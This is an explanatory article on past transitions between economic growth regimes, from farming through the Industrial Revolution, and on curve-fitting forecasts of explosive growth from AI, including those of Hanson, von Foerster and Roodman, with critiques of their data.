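# Historical transitions between economic growth regimes and forecasts of AI-driven growth

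## Growth rates, inputs and what counts as a change of regime

Economic growth is an increase in the amount of goods and services that people produce. Economists measure it by the value of a year's production, adjusted for price changes, which is called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. A growth regime is a long period in which output grows at a roughly stable average rate that differs clearly from the rate before it. Growth has changed speed only a few times, most clearly around the spread of farming and around the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will start a new regime. Their forecasts range from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth a year to world output doubling repeatedly. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about the inputs to production and how fast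 each of them can grow.

### Total output and output per person

Total output is population multiplied by output per person, so when growth rates are low, its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Robert Lucas estimated in *The Industrial Revolution* (2004) that world production grew from $6.5 trillion in 1960 to $31 trillion in 2000, in 1985 dollars, or about 4% a year. Population grew from 3 billion to 6.1 billion over the same period, or about 1.7% a year, which leaves about 2.3% a year for output per person.

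Before 1800 or so, nearly all growth was growth in the number of people. Lucas has world population rising from around 160 million in year 0 to perhaps 700 million in 1750, while income per person stayed near $600 a year. Total output must then have risen about fourfold too, and it could hardly have done so without better technology. Spread over 1,750 years, a fourfold rise is about 0.08% a year. A chart of output per person over those centuries is flat; a chart of total output slopes upward, and more steeply towards the end. Lucas notes that even the date of the Industrial Revolution depends on the choice. Judged by income per person it began no earlier than the late eighteenth century, and judged by total product it began centuries before. (The early output figures are not independent measurements. Lucas multiplied population by an income that he assumed to be constant, having inferred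 it from the poorest societies of recent times.)

The usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. Better farming raises incomes, higher incomes let more children survive, and the extra people crowd onto the same land until income falls back to where it started. In the simple model in Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), doubling technology eventually doubles the population and leaves income unchanged. They tested the idea across countries for the years 1 to 1500, using the time since each region took up farming as a proxy for its technology. A 1% longer history of farming went with about 1.1% more people per square kilometre in 1500. The estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth as large as those on population and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income data for the period are sparse, so failing to find an effect would be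 weak evidence by itself, but the small size of the estimates is stronger evidence. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas, and Ashraf and Galor concede that some of its estimates remain controversial.

### Rates and doubling times

At a steady annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For rates of a few percent, this is approximately 70 divided by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
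|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |
| 100% | 1 | about 1 million |

The same formula also gives the growth rate needed to double output in a given time. To double in 15 years, an economy has to grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7% a year. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), projects that total US output will grow by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. At that rate, output would double in 39 years.

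Growth figures for total output and output per person are easy to confuse. The economist Basil Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, writes that the doubling time of world GDP has fallen from 100,000 years in the distant past to about 35 years today. But 35 years is the doubling time for 2% growth, which is the rate for output per person in the United States. At Lucas's 4% rate for total world output between 1960 and 2000, output doubles every 18 years.

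### What production needs

Economists summarise how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. The standard one, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and, in competitive markets, equals capital's share of income. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. In terms of growth rates the product becomes a sum:

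growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L

Growth accounting means putting measured numbers into that line and taking TFP as the remainder. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this every year. According to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in private business outside farming grew by an average of 2.9% a year between 1987 and 2025, while capital grew by 3.4% and labour by 1.4%. Capital and labour combined grew by 2.1%, which implies that a is about 0.35. Capital therefore contributed about 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour 0.9. That leaves 0.8 for TFP, or 0.9 in the published table because of rounding. Labour grew more slowly than capital, and part of its growth reflects a better-educated and more experienced workforce, as hours worked grew by only 0.9% a year.

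TFP is only a remainder, and BLS lists technological change, efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses among the things that affect it. Not all of AI's contribution would appear in TFP, because BLS counts computers and software as capital. A purchased system that did a clerk's job would appear at least partly under K.

Suppose now that capital doubles while the workforce and its techniques stay as they are. With a at 0.35, output rises by about 27%. To get another 27% the economy must double its capital again, which takes twice as many new machines as the first time. These are diminishing returns, and they limit what saving can do. New machines come out of output, and if output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, the growth of that stock slows as well, until capital merely keeps pace with output. Setting the two growth rates equal in the accounting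 line gives the long-run result:

growth of Y = (growth of A) / (1−a) + growth of L

With the BLS figures, the formula gives 0.9 / 0.65 + 1.4, or about 2.8% a year, close to the 2.9% that BLS recorded. The saving rate does not appear in the formula, so in this model a country that saves more ends up richer but does not grow faster forever. Lucas makes the same point when he writes that the modern theory has to assume continuous improvement in technology or skills to drive growth.

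Capital and labour differ in this calculation because they grow in different ways. Capital is an accumulable input, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines as one whose stock people can increase by reinvesting output. Land is the classic fixed factor because investment cannot produce much more of it. Human labour today is more like land than machines, since its growth doesn't depend on the economy having more output to invest. Until about 1800, extra output led to population growth, but now, as Lucas observes, the rich can afford larger families than the poor and choose not to have them. Estimates from the Federal Reserve (2026) put growth of the potential US labour force in 2026 close to zero, at less than a twentieth of its 2024 pace.

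How much a slow-growing input holds back the rest depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. At zero, machines and workers can be used only in fixed proportions, just as a second lorry is useless without a second driver. The Cobb–Douglas function sets the elasticity at 1.

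The differences become large when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose capital and labour start out equally important in an economy, and its capital then increases 100-fold with no additional workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output not quite doubles, and no further amount of capital could make it more than double. Output rises tenfold with an elasticity of 1, about thirtyfold with 2, and about fiftyfold if machines are perfect substitutes for people. The scarcer input therefore limits output when the elasticity is below 1, while above 1 there is no such limit and capital can drive growth on its own. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take the elasticity between capital and labour today to be no higher than 1. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for systems that would make capital a close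 enough substitute for labour to remove the limit.

### Telling a new regime from a boom

A spending boom can raise growth for a few years without changing the underlying regime. By late 2026 the United States was spending about 2.5% of GDP on data centres and their equipment, more than at the height of the telecoms buildout of the 1990s. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) simulated the buildout using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because firms import most of the equipment, or by 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices was included. Both effects work through demand, and in the model they reverse if the spending and stock-market gains disappear. The simulation excluded any productivity gains from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo,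 Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far.

A one-off rise in the level of output is harder to tell from a new regime, because it can be large and permanent. An economy growing at 2% a year expands by 35% in 15 years. If a technology also raises its output once by 49%, and that gain arrives evenly over the same 15 years, output doubles, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth would be 4.7% a year throughout that period and then return to 2%. Nobody looking only at the growth rate in year ten could tell whether this was a one-off rise or a new regime, and even the full doubling would not settle the question.

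Catch-up growth comes largely from adopting techniques and building capital that already exist elsewhere, and it fades as the gap with richer countries closes. Halperin notes that Japan and South Korea were about as poor around 1900 as sub-Saharan Africa is now, and that both have since come close to American incomes. Lucas attributes the unprecedented pace of world growth after the war mainly to such countries, and expects it to fall back towards 3% a year as fewer countries are left to catch up. World output can therefore speed up without any change in frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the most advanced economies. Frontier growth has been remarkably steady in the United States, where Halperin puts it at 2% a year for 150 years, and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers didn't change the trend for long.

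Recovery from a disaster can also produce very high growth rates, so Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only when a year's gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Their threshold matches the 30% a year in a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, from which the term "explosive growth" in this debate largely comes. Explosive growth is a separate test from a change of regime. Frontier growth that settled at 5% a year for half a century would be a new regime but not explosive. A single burst of automation could also push growth above 30% for a year or two, after which the old regime would resume, and Erdil and Besiroglu allow that a surge from rapid automation might be temporary.

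So a new regime requires a higher growth rate at the frontier that lasts after any one-off gains have run out. There is no agreed number of years it must last, and growth rates alone can only identify a new regime some time after it has begun. Evidence about mechanisms can come sooner. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, treats Malthusian stagnation and modern growth as distinct regimes that differ in mechanism as well as speed. Under Malthusian stagnation, better technology eventually led to a larger population rather than the higher incomes it brings under modern growth. Trammell and Korinek point to a similar marker for the present regime. The long-run growth rate of output per person and labour's share of income have both been roughly constant in industrial countries since Nicholas Kaldor described these regularities in 1957. Both would break if machines became good substitutes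 for workers across the economy. By contrast, a boom in data-centre construction gives no reason to expect labour's share to fall towards zero.

AI might turn labour, the input that grows slowest today, into one that firms can increase by investing, as they do with machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call this input "artificial labour" because it does the work of people in production. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the workforce grows each year by the money invested in AI divided by the cost of a system that does one person's work, minus whatever wears out. More output then pays for more labour, which produces more output, and the labour term in the long-run formula is no longer tied to births and migration. AI has advanced furthest in cognitive labour, the work that people do by thinking, but much of production also needs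 physical labour, buildings, energy and land. How much growth could rise, and for how long, depends on which inputs remain scarce once AI can do cognitive work cheaply.

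## What the records show about past accelerations

Official figures for national output go back less than a century in most countries. For earlier periods, economic historians reconstruct output from records kept for other purposes, such as manor accounts and tax receipts. England has enough of these records to support annual estimates from about 1270. Comparable estimates for the whole world exist only for recent times, and the first farmers left no written records. Charts of long-run growth often draw a single line through both the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, although the evidence for the spread of farming is far weaker.

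### World output before 1500

Like Lucas's early figures, any series of world output that starts in prehistory multiplies population by an assumed income. Many growth economists take their population figures from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, whose table goes back to one million BC. For the earliest dates, Kremer used estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 had multiplied the inhabited area by an assumed population density. From 10,000 BC, Kremer mostly followed Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*, which is also the source of Ashraf and Galor's population data. In 1998 the economist J. Bradford De Long used these populations to construct a series for world output. He had no income data for early periods, so he inferred incomes from the speed of population growth, on the Malthusian reasoning that a faster-growing population must have been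 better fed. His output series therefore adds little information to the population series for those periods.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's world population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. That period includes the millennia in which farming first spread. Later figures are better, but still not good. Even for 1500 to 1800, Garfinkel calls the population numbers for most of the world "guesstimates", and he notes that estimates made in the 1970s of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks that nobody knows much about growth rates before then.

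How much the errors matter depends on the comparison. In Kremer's table, the world's population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or about 0.04% a year. Lucas's figures imply about twice that rate between year 0 and 1750, which looks like an acceleration within the farming era. Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could change the result of such a comparison, and that the real error could easily be larger. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That would mean only about 13,000 people were alive in 10,000 BC, so growth must have sped up. But if the ancient population was larger than the atlas's figures imply, and only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a multiple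 of about 100. That is close enough to the 42 in Kremer's table to remove most of the case for an acceleration.

The historian Ian Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, used a different measure, the energy that each person captures per day, which he estimated from archaeology, texts and studies of living societies. In his series, energy capture grows very slowly from 14,000 BC, faster after plough farming began in the Middle East around 6000 BC, and faster again after the first states appeared there around 3000 BC. It also falls for centuries at a time, and did not regain its Roman peak until about 1100, in China. Morris calls the view that nothing happened before 1800 "dead wrong". However, his estimates follow the peak at each date instead of a world average, and they are close to figures that an earlier author had published without sources. His disagreement with that view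 is also smaller than it sounds, because he reckons that average incomes probably rose by less than 50% between 1000 BC and AD 175, or less than 0.04% a year, and then lost part of the gain.

### Population growth before and after farming

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates, which give the age of charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people leave more remains, so archaeologists count the dates from a region in each period, correct for the decay of older material, and treat the result as a measure of relative population.

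Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Early farming societies in Europe grew at about the same long-run rate. Zahid and his colleagues concluded that the evidence does not link the arrival of farming to faster long-run growth. They checked their results against a compilation of population estimates that does not use radiocarbon, which showed growth of 0.03% to 0.05% a year on each continent. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the compilation draws on the older literature, and Garfinkel criticized early numbers of that kind.

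Skeletons suggest that birth rates rose with the arrival of farming. A high share of young people among the dead is a sign of a high birth rate. According to *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, an index of that share rose from a median of 0.16 in pre-farming cemeteries to 0.27 in farmers' cemeteries. The pattern suggests about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly a thousand years of relative stability. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a survey of 200 cemeteries by Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, who estimates that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10.

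Both findings can be true, because long-run growth in prehistory was the small difference between large numbers of births and deaths. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, with the mortality of recent foragers, 4.11 births per woman would have produced growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 births would have doubled that rate. Ten births per woman with unchanged mortality would have meant growth of roughly 3% a year, which no ancient population could have sustained for long. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births within a few centuries. *A model of long-term population growth* describes the same Malthusian sequence in its survey of the field, with births and deaths moving back towards balance after the initial growth.

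In the central Mediterranean, even the gain was hard to sustain. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates from the region to produce a curve that rises from 8,100 years ago, peaks about 600 years later and then declines for a thousand years. On this evidence, the arrival of farming in a region looks more like a one-time rise in output than a new growth regime. World population could still have grown faster for millennia as farming spread from region to region, or as farmers improved their methods. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect before the middle of the period since the last ice age, thousands of years after the first farmers.

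Radiocarbon curves also miss short-term population swings. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) compared growth rates from these curves with censuses of recent foragers, most of whose populations grew by 1% to 2% a year. At such rates, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so crashes must have followed the booms. Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland show such swings in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. To test whether radiocarbon would detect them, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, sampled 5,000 dates from it and plotted the usual curve. The curve showed the long-term trend in average population but none of the swings.

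That failure matters less for growth regimes than for demography, because a regime is a long-run average. Tallavaara and Jørgensen also argue that forager populations can grow in the long run only if their environment becomes more productive. If so, forager and early farming populations could have grown at the same 0.04% for different reasons, the foragers because the climate improved and the farmers because their techniques did.

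Other weaknesses could bias the rates themselves. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* points out that a well-funded excavation may produce many dates and a rescue dig at a similar site only one or two. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* repeats a concern from earlier work that the number of dates may also reflect how much energy people used, not only how many people there were. Christiano distrusts the method most when a population changes how it lives and what it leaves behind, as foragers do when they take up farming. Garfinkel, who trusts radiocarbon more than the atlas figures, still put the chance at about one in three that it is useless for telling smooth acceleration from sudden jumps.

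Genetic evidence has not settled the matter. In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) looked for past changes in population size in the DNA of more than 1,700 people from 20 populations. They found several, but most were much older than farming and none coincided with its arrival. They regard the archaeological evidence for a population increase as strong, so they think their analysis failed to detect it. Farming eventually supported far more people than foraging could have, but whether and when farming raised the long-run growth rate remains unknown.

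### Britain from 1270 to 1913

England's records are much better. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains how he and four colleagues estimated annual output for England from 1270 to 1700 and for Great Britain from then until 1870. They estimated crop output by multiplying acreage by yield, using manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' estates from 1553 and farm accounts from 1720. No source covers the years between 1492 and 1553, so they inferred farm output for that period from prices and wages. Much of the industrial series comes from export records, lists of blast furnaces and a tax on tin. The evidence for services is weaker. The team assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per person in that part of the economy. The population figures before 1541 are themselves based on counts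 of tenants in a sample of manors.

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) extended the series to 1913 and estimated the trend in output per person between a few turning points.

| Period | Trend growth per person, % a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
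| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

Output per person doubles in about 2,300 years at the first of these rates and in 68 years at the last. The intervals are narrow partly because the method assumes that the trend was a straight line between turning points, which Crafts and Mills chose by eye, guided by the historical narrative. When they used a smoothing method that lets the trend bend freely, the uncertainty was so large that no difference between periods was statistically significant. An earlier statistical study that allowed two breaks put them in 1582 and 1853. The contrast between the Middle Ages and the late nineteenth century appears whichever method is used, but the dates of the changes in between depend on the method.

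Output per person in England grew as fast in two earlier periods as it did during the Industrial Revolution. In the half-century after the Black Death, it grew by 0.76% a year, against 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth century. Total output was falling, but the plague had killed nearly half the population, so the survivors had more land and equipment each. Crafts and Mills find that output per person rose once, by about 40%, and then resumed its old trend of 0.03% growth a year. The second period of fast growth, after 1650, also came while population was flat or slightly falling. Some of that growth may have been catch-up, since England had been one of Europe's poorer economies a century earlier.

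Between 1800 and the 1850s, population grew by 1.34% a year and output by 2.08%. Broadberry follows the economist Simon Kuznets in treating simultaneous growth in population and output per person as the mark of modern growth. This combination also makes the acceleration much larger in total output than in output per person. Total output had grown by only 0.22% a year from the 1270s to 1700.

Economic historians have long disagreed about how suddenly growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that growth surged in the late eighteenth century. By 1992, Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley had revised those estimates sharply downwards, largely by giving the booming cotton industry less weight in the total. Broadberry's team found an acceleration close to theirs, estimating that growth per person rose from 0.19% a year in the first half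 of the eighteenth century to 0.44% in the second half and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. Joel Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* describes how such lower estimates led some of his colleagues to call the Industrial Revolution "a concept too many".

Gregory Clark argues in *The Industrial Revolution*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, that the acceleration was sudden. By Clark's measure, growth in the efficiency of the English economy rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. He has also built a rival output series from people's incomes, in which the English were no richer during the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier. If Clark is right, the growth that Broadberry's team finds before 1700 did not last or never happened, and the later acceleration was sharper.

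Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Broadberry reports growth accounts in which TFP grew by 0.31% a year from the 1690s to the 1830s and by 0.36% from then to the 1860s, which is hardly a break. These accounts count education and skills as a separate input, which leaves less growth for TFP to explain. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson attribute much of the acceleration to production becoming less dependent on land, according to a summary of their work in *Explosive growth from substitution*. For Broadberry, Britain stood out because its economy seldom shrank, and only mildly when it did. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, likewise describes growth before the Industrial Revolution as "slow, intermittent, and reversible", and calls the change a phase transition. An economy that shrinks less often can grow faster on average even if its good years are no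 better.

The sudden and gradual accounts of the acceleration agree more than the debate suggests. Both put growth per person near zero in the Middle Ages and around 1% a year by the mid nineteenth century. Even in Clark's account, the sudden change took about two generations.

### Two per cent a year since the 1870s

After Britain's acceleration, the United States took the lead. Its output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year, increasing nearly twentyfold in 150 years. Halperin points to the Great Depression as the only visible dip in this trend.

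Growth has not been this steady in every rich country. Broadberry's figures put British growth per person at 0.2% a year from 1913 to 1929, 2.4% from 1950 to 1973 and 0.3% from 2007 to 2018. The United States was also not at the frontier for the whole 150 years. Its output per worker was about 10% below Britain's around 1870 and 18% above it by 1910. Growth at the frontier therefore roughly doubled when the United States overtook Britain, from Britain's 1% or a little less to America's 2%. Catch-up may explain some of the early American growth, but it cannot explain why the same rate continued for a century after the United States had moved ahead.

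The steady trend is evidence against the view that each major technology brings a new growth regime. Electricity changed factories and homes, and computers changed almost every office, but neither was followed by a lasting acceleration. One explanation is that growth would have slowed without them as older technologies were exhausted. If so, AI might be needed just to keep growth at 2%. Another explanation, from Mokyr, is that GDP increasingly misses what new technology contributes. He writes that statisticians designed it for a "wheat-and-steel economy" and that they struggle to value better digital products and services. Such mismeasurement could hide a modest change in the trend, but it could hardly hide output doubling every few years.

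Neither reply gives a reason to expect AI to raise the rate. A forecaster who expects that has to name something AI would change that electricity and computers did not. The obvious candidate is the supply of labour, which neither of those technologies turned into an input that can be accumulated. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation, had found no decisive evidence of one.

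### How good the evidence is for each shift

The rates below are percentages per year. The first two rows are for population, which stands in for total output, and the others are for output per person.

| Shift | Before | After | Time taken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of farming | about 0.04 | about 0.04 in the long run, with faster bursts | Bursts of several centuries in each region | Poor: a lasting rise in the rate is itself in doubt |
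| Later farming era, AD 1 to 1750 | about 0.04 | about 0.08 | Unknown | Poor: depends on the population of AD 1 |
| England after the 1660s | 0.03 | 0.84, then 0.27 from 1707 | A few decades | Fair: annual estimates, but Clark's series disagrees |
| Industrial Revolution in Britain | 0.27 | 1.03 | 50 to 100 years | Good for the rise, fair for its timing |
| Lead passes from Britain to the United States | about 1 | about 2 | Some decades before 1910 | Good for the rates; the share due to catch-up is unclear |
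| Electricity, cars and computers in the United States | about 2 | about 2 | No lasting change | Good, though GDP may miss gains in quality |

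## Forecasts made by extrapolating the long record

Several researchers have fitted curves to the long record of growth and extended them beyond the present. One curve leads to an economy that doubles every two weeks, another to infinite output in the 2040s, and a third to productivity growth that slows a little every year. The curves differ mainly in how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Those that start in prehistory rely on guesses about ancient populations, so a close fit to the early data is weak evidence for them.

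### A sequence of exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. In the May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted such a sequence to 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and AD 2000. Most of the estimates are De Long's, but for the time before 10,000 BC Hanson substituted two newer population figures. One of these, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper. Roodman (2020) noted in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the 1984 paper's own figures for area and density multiply to 9.65 million, which is more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BC.

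If the modes did not affect one another, world output would be the sum of their separate outputs. Hanson found that a sum needed four terms to fit well, and that one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious mode in history. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore combined the modes with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, in which a number p sets how abrupt each transition is:

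Y = (X^p + Z^p)^(1/p)

X is what the old growth mode would produce alone, and Z is what the new mode would produce alone. When p is 1, the formula adds X and Z. The switch between modes is sharper when p is higher and more gradual when p is near zero. With this formula, three modes were enough to fit the record, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Doublings of output it added | p of the transition into it |
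|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The growth rate in this formula is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight shifts from the old mode to the new. With p at 2.4, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in fewer than three of farming's doubling times, or about 2,400 years. With p at 0.094, the same rise in industry's weight takes 67 of industry's much shorter doubling times, or about 430 years. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one displaced the other, while farming and industry made each other more productive.

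Hanson's formula can now be tested against actual growth. In 2020, when the old and new modes are equal in size, each has half the weight, so the formula gives world growth of between 5% and 6% a year. Growth should then keep rising towards 11.6%, which doubles output every 6.3 years. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. De Long's series includes an allowance for better goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800, but adding that still leaves recent growth below 4.5%, so the acceleration that the curve implies for the early twenty-first century has not happened.

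Hanson tested both versions himself by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-term sum gave a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The three-mode version, which he preferred, gave only a 22-fold rise because it had industry taking over in 2060. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. The test was only partial, because he had chosen both formulas after seeing data for the whole twentieth century.

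To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump in speed would resemble the earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 150 times faster than farming. His third ratio came from the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson expects a doubling time in "days, not years". If industry had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

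The estimate of the speed, which Hanson called "remarkably precise", gets its precision from the choice of formula. His four-term sum fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but puts the next doubling time between 18 days and four years.

### Hyperbolic growth and the doomsday of 2026

Hyperbolic growth needs no separate modes, because one equation covers all of history:

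dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s y^B, so B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. At B = 0 it does not respond, and growth is exponential. At B = 1 an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side,

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

and integrate from a starting value y₀ at time 0:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

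If B is positive, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(B s y₀^B), when y becomes infinite. The waiting time is 1 divided by the product of B and the starting growth rate.

The same result follows from doubling times, without calculus. Each doubling on this curve takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, and because the intervals shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. The table starts from the most recent doubling of world output, which took 19 years and ended in 2019.

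| B | Kind of growth | Next three doublings (years) | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | constant yearly amounts | 38, 76, 152 | never |
| 0 | exponential | 19, 19, 19 | never |
| 0.55 | hyperbolic | 13, 8.9, 6.1 | 2060 |
| 1 | hyperbolic | 9.5, 4.8, 2.4 | 2038 |

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of world population. They argued that people interact, for instance by copying one another's innovations, so a population's growth rate should depend on its size. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) remarks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they evidently chose the date as a joke.

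Their B was close to 1, so the growth rate on the curve is about 1 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date. That gives 1.7% in 1968, 10% in 2016 and 100% in 2025. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. On the predicted date, a little over eight billion people were alive. The curve had fitted two millennia of population growth, but it failed within about a decade of publication because women in most of the world began to have fewer children. The same failure does not necessarily apply to output, which kept growing after births fell.

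### Roodman's curve with chance added

Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to world output and added random shocks:

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s is von Foerster's. The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten techniques, and dW is a random shock whose size depends on σ. In the model, a plague or a lucky invention therefore changes all later growth, as it would in reality. Output takes off before 3000 BC in one simulated history, and in others it has not taken off by AD 5000. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he concedes that it may not match how random history has been.

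Roodman's preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, sampled once a decade after 1950. It puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median year of infinite output at 2047. Roodman calls this event an explosion, a stricter use of the word than Davidson's. A curve with these values passes Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth about seven years earlier, around 2040. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite.

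The estimate of B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 across four versions of the series. Extending the preferred series back to one million BC moved the median date to 2041, or to 2060 with yearly data after 1950. Roodman also tested the effect of errors in the early figures by multiplying or dividing the oldest ones by 2.7 and the later ones by progressively less. This moved the median date by only three or four years. Because the test shifts all these figures in the same direction, it does not cover errors at single dates, such as in the population figure for AD 1.

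Roodman then tested how well his model would have predicted each figure from the earlier ones. If the model were right, the actual values should be spread evenly across the range of simulated outcomes. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of simulations starting in 1700, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was thus too fast to be an ordinary fluctuation, even in a model that allows for a lot of random variation. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicted, with four values in a row well below the middle of the range.

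Recent growth has been much slower than hyperbolic extrapolation predicts. In Lucas's figures, world output doubled about two and a quarter times between 1960 and 2000. On a hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55, that pace implies that the next doubling would take about nine years, but it took 19.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because real innovations take time to spread. Such delays would still allow very fast growth. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could "spike or plunge", and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a spike. This conclusion is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, since it widens the range of futures to take seriously but does not identify which are likely.

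### One step or a steady acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people might otherwise think. He finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, a single change from a constant, slow growth rate to a constant, higher one. Extrapolating from that pattern would predict continued growth at the present rate. Modern growth started in one country with a tiny share of the world's people, which fits a phase transition better than it fits hyperbolic growth, in which the size of the world economy sets the growth rate.

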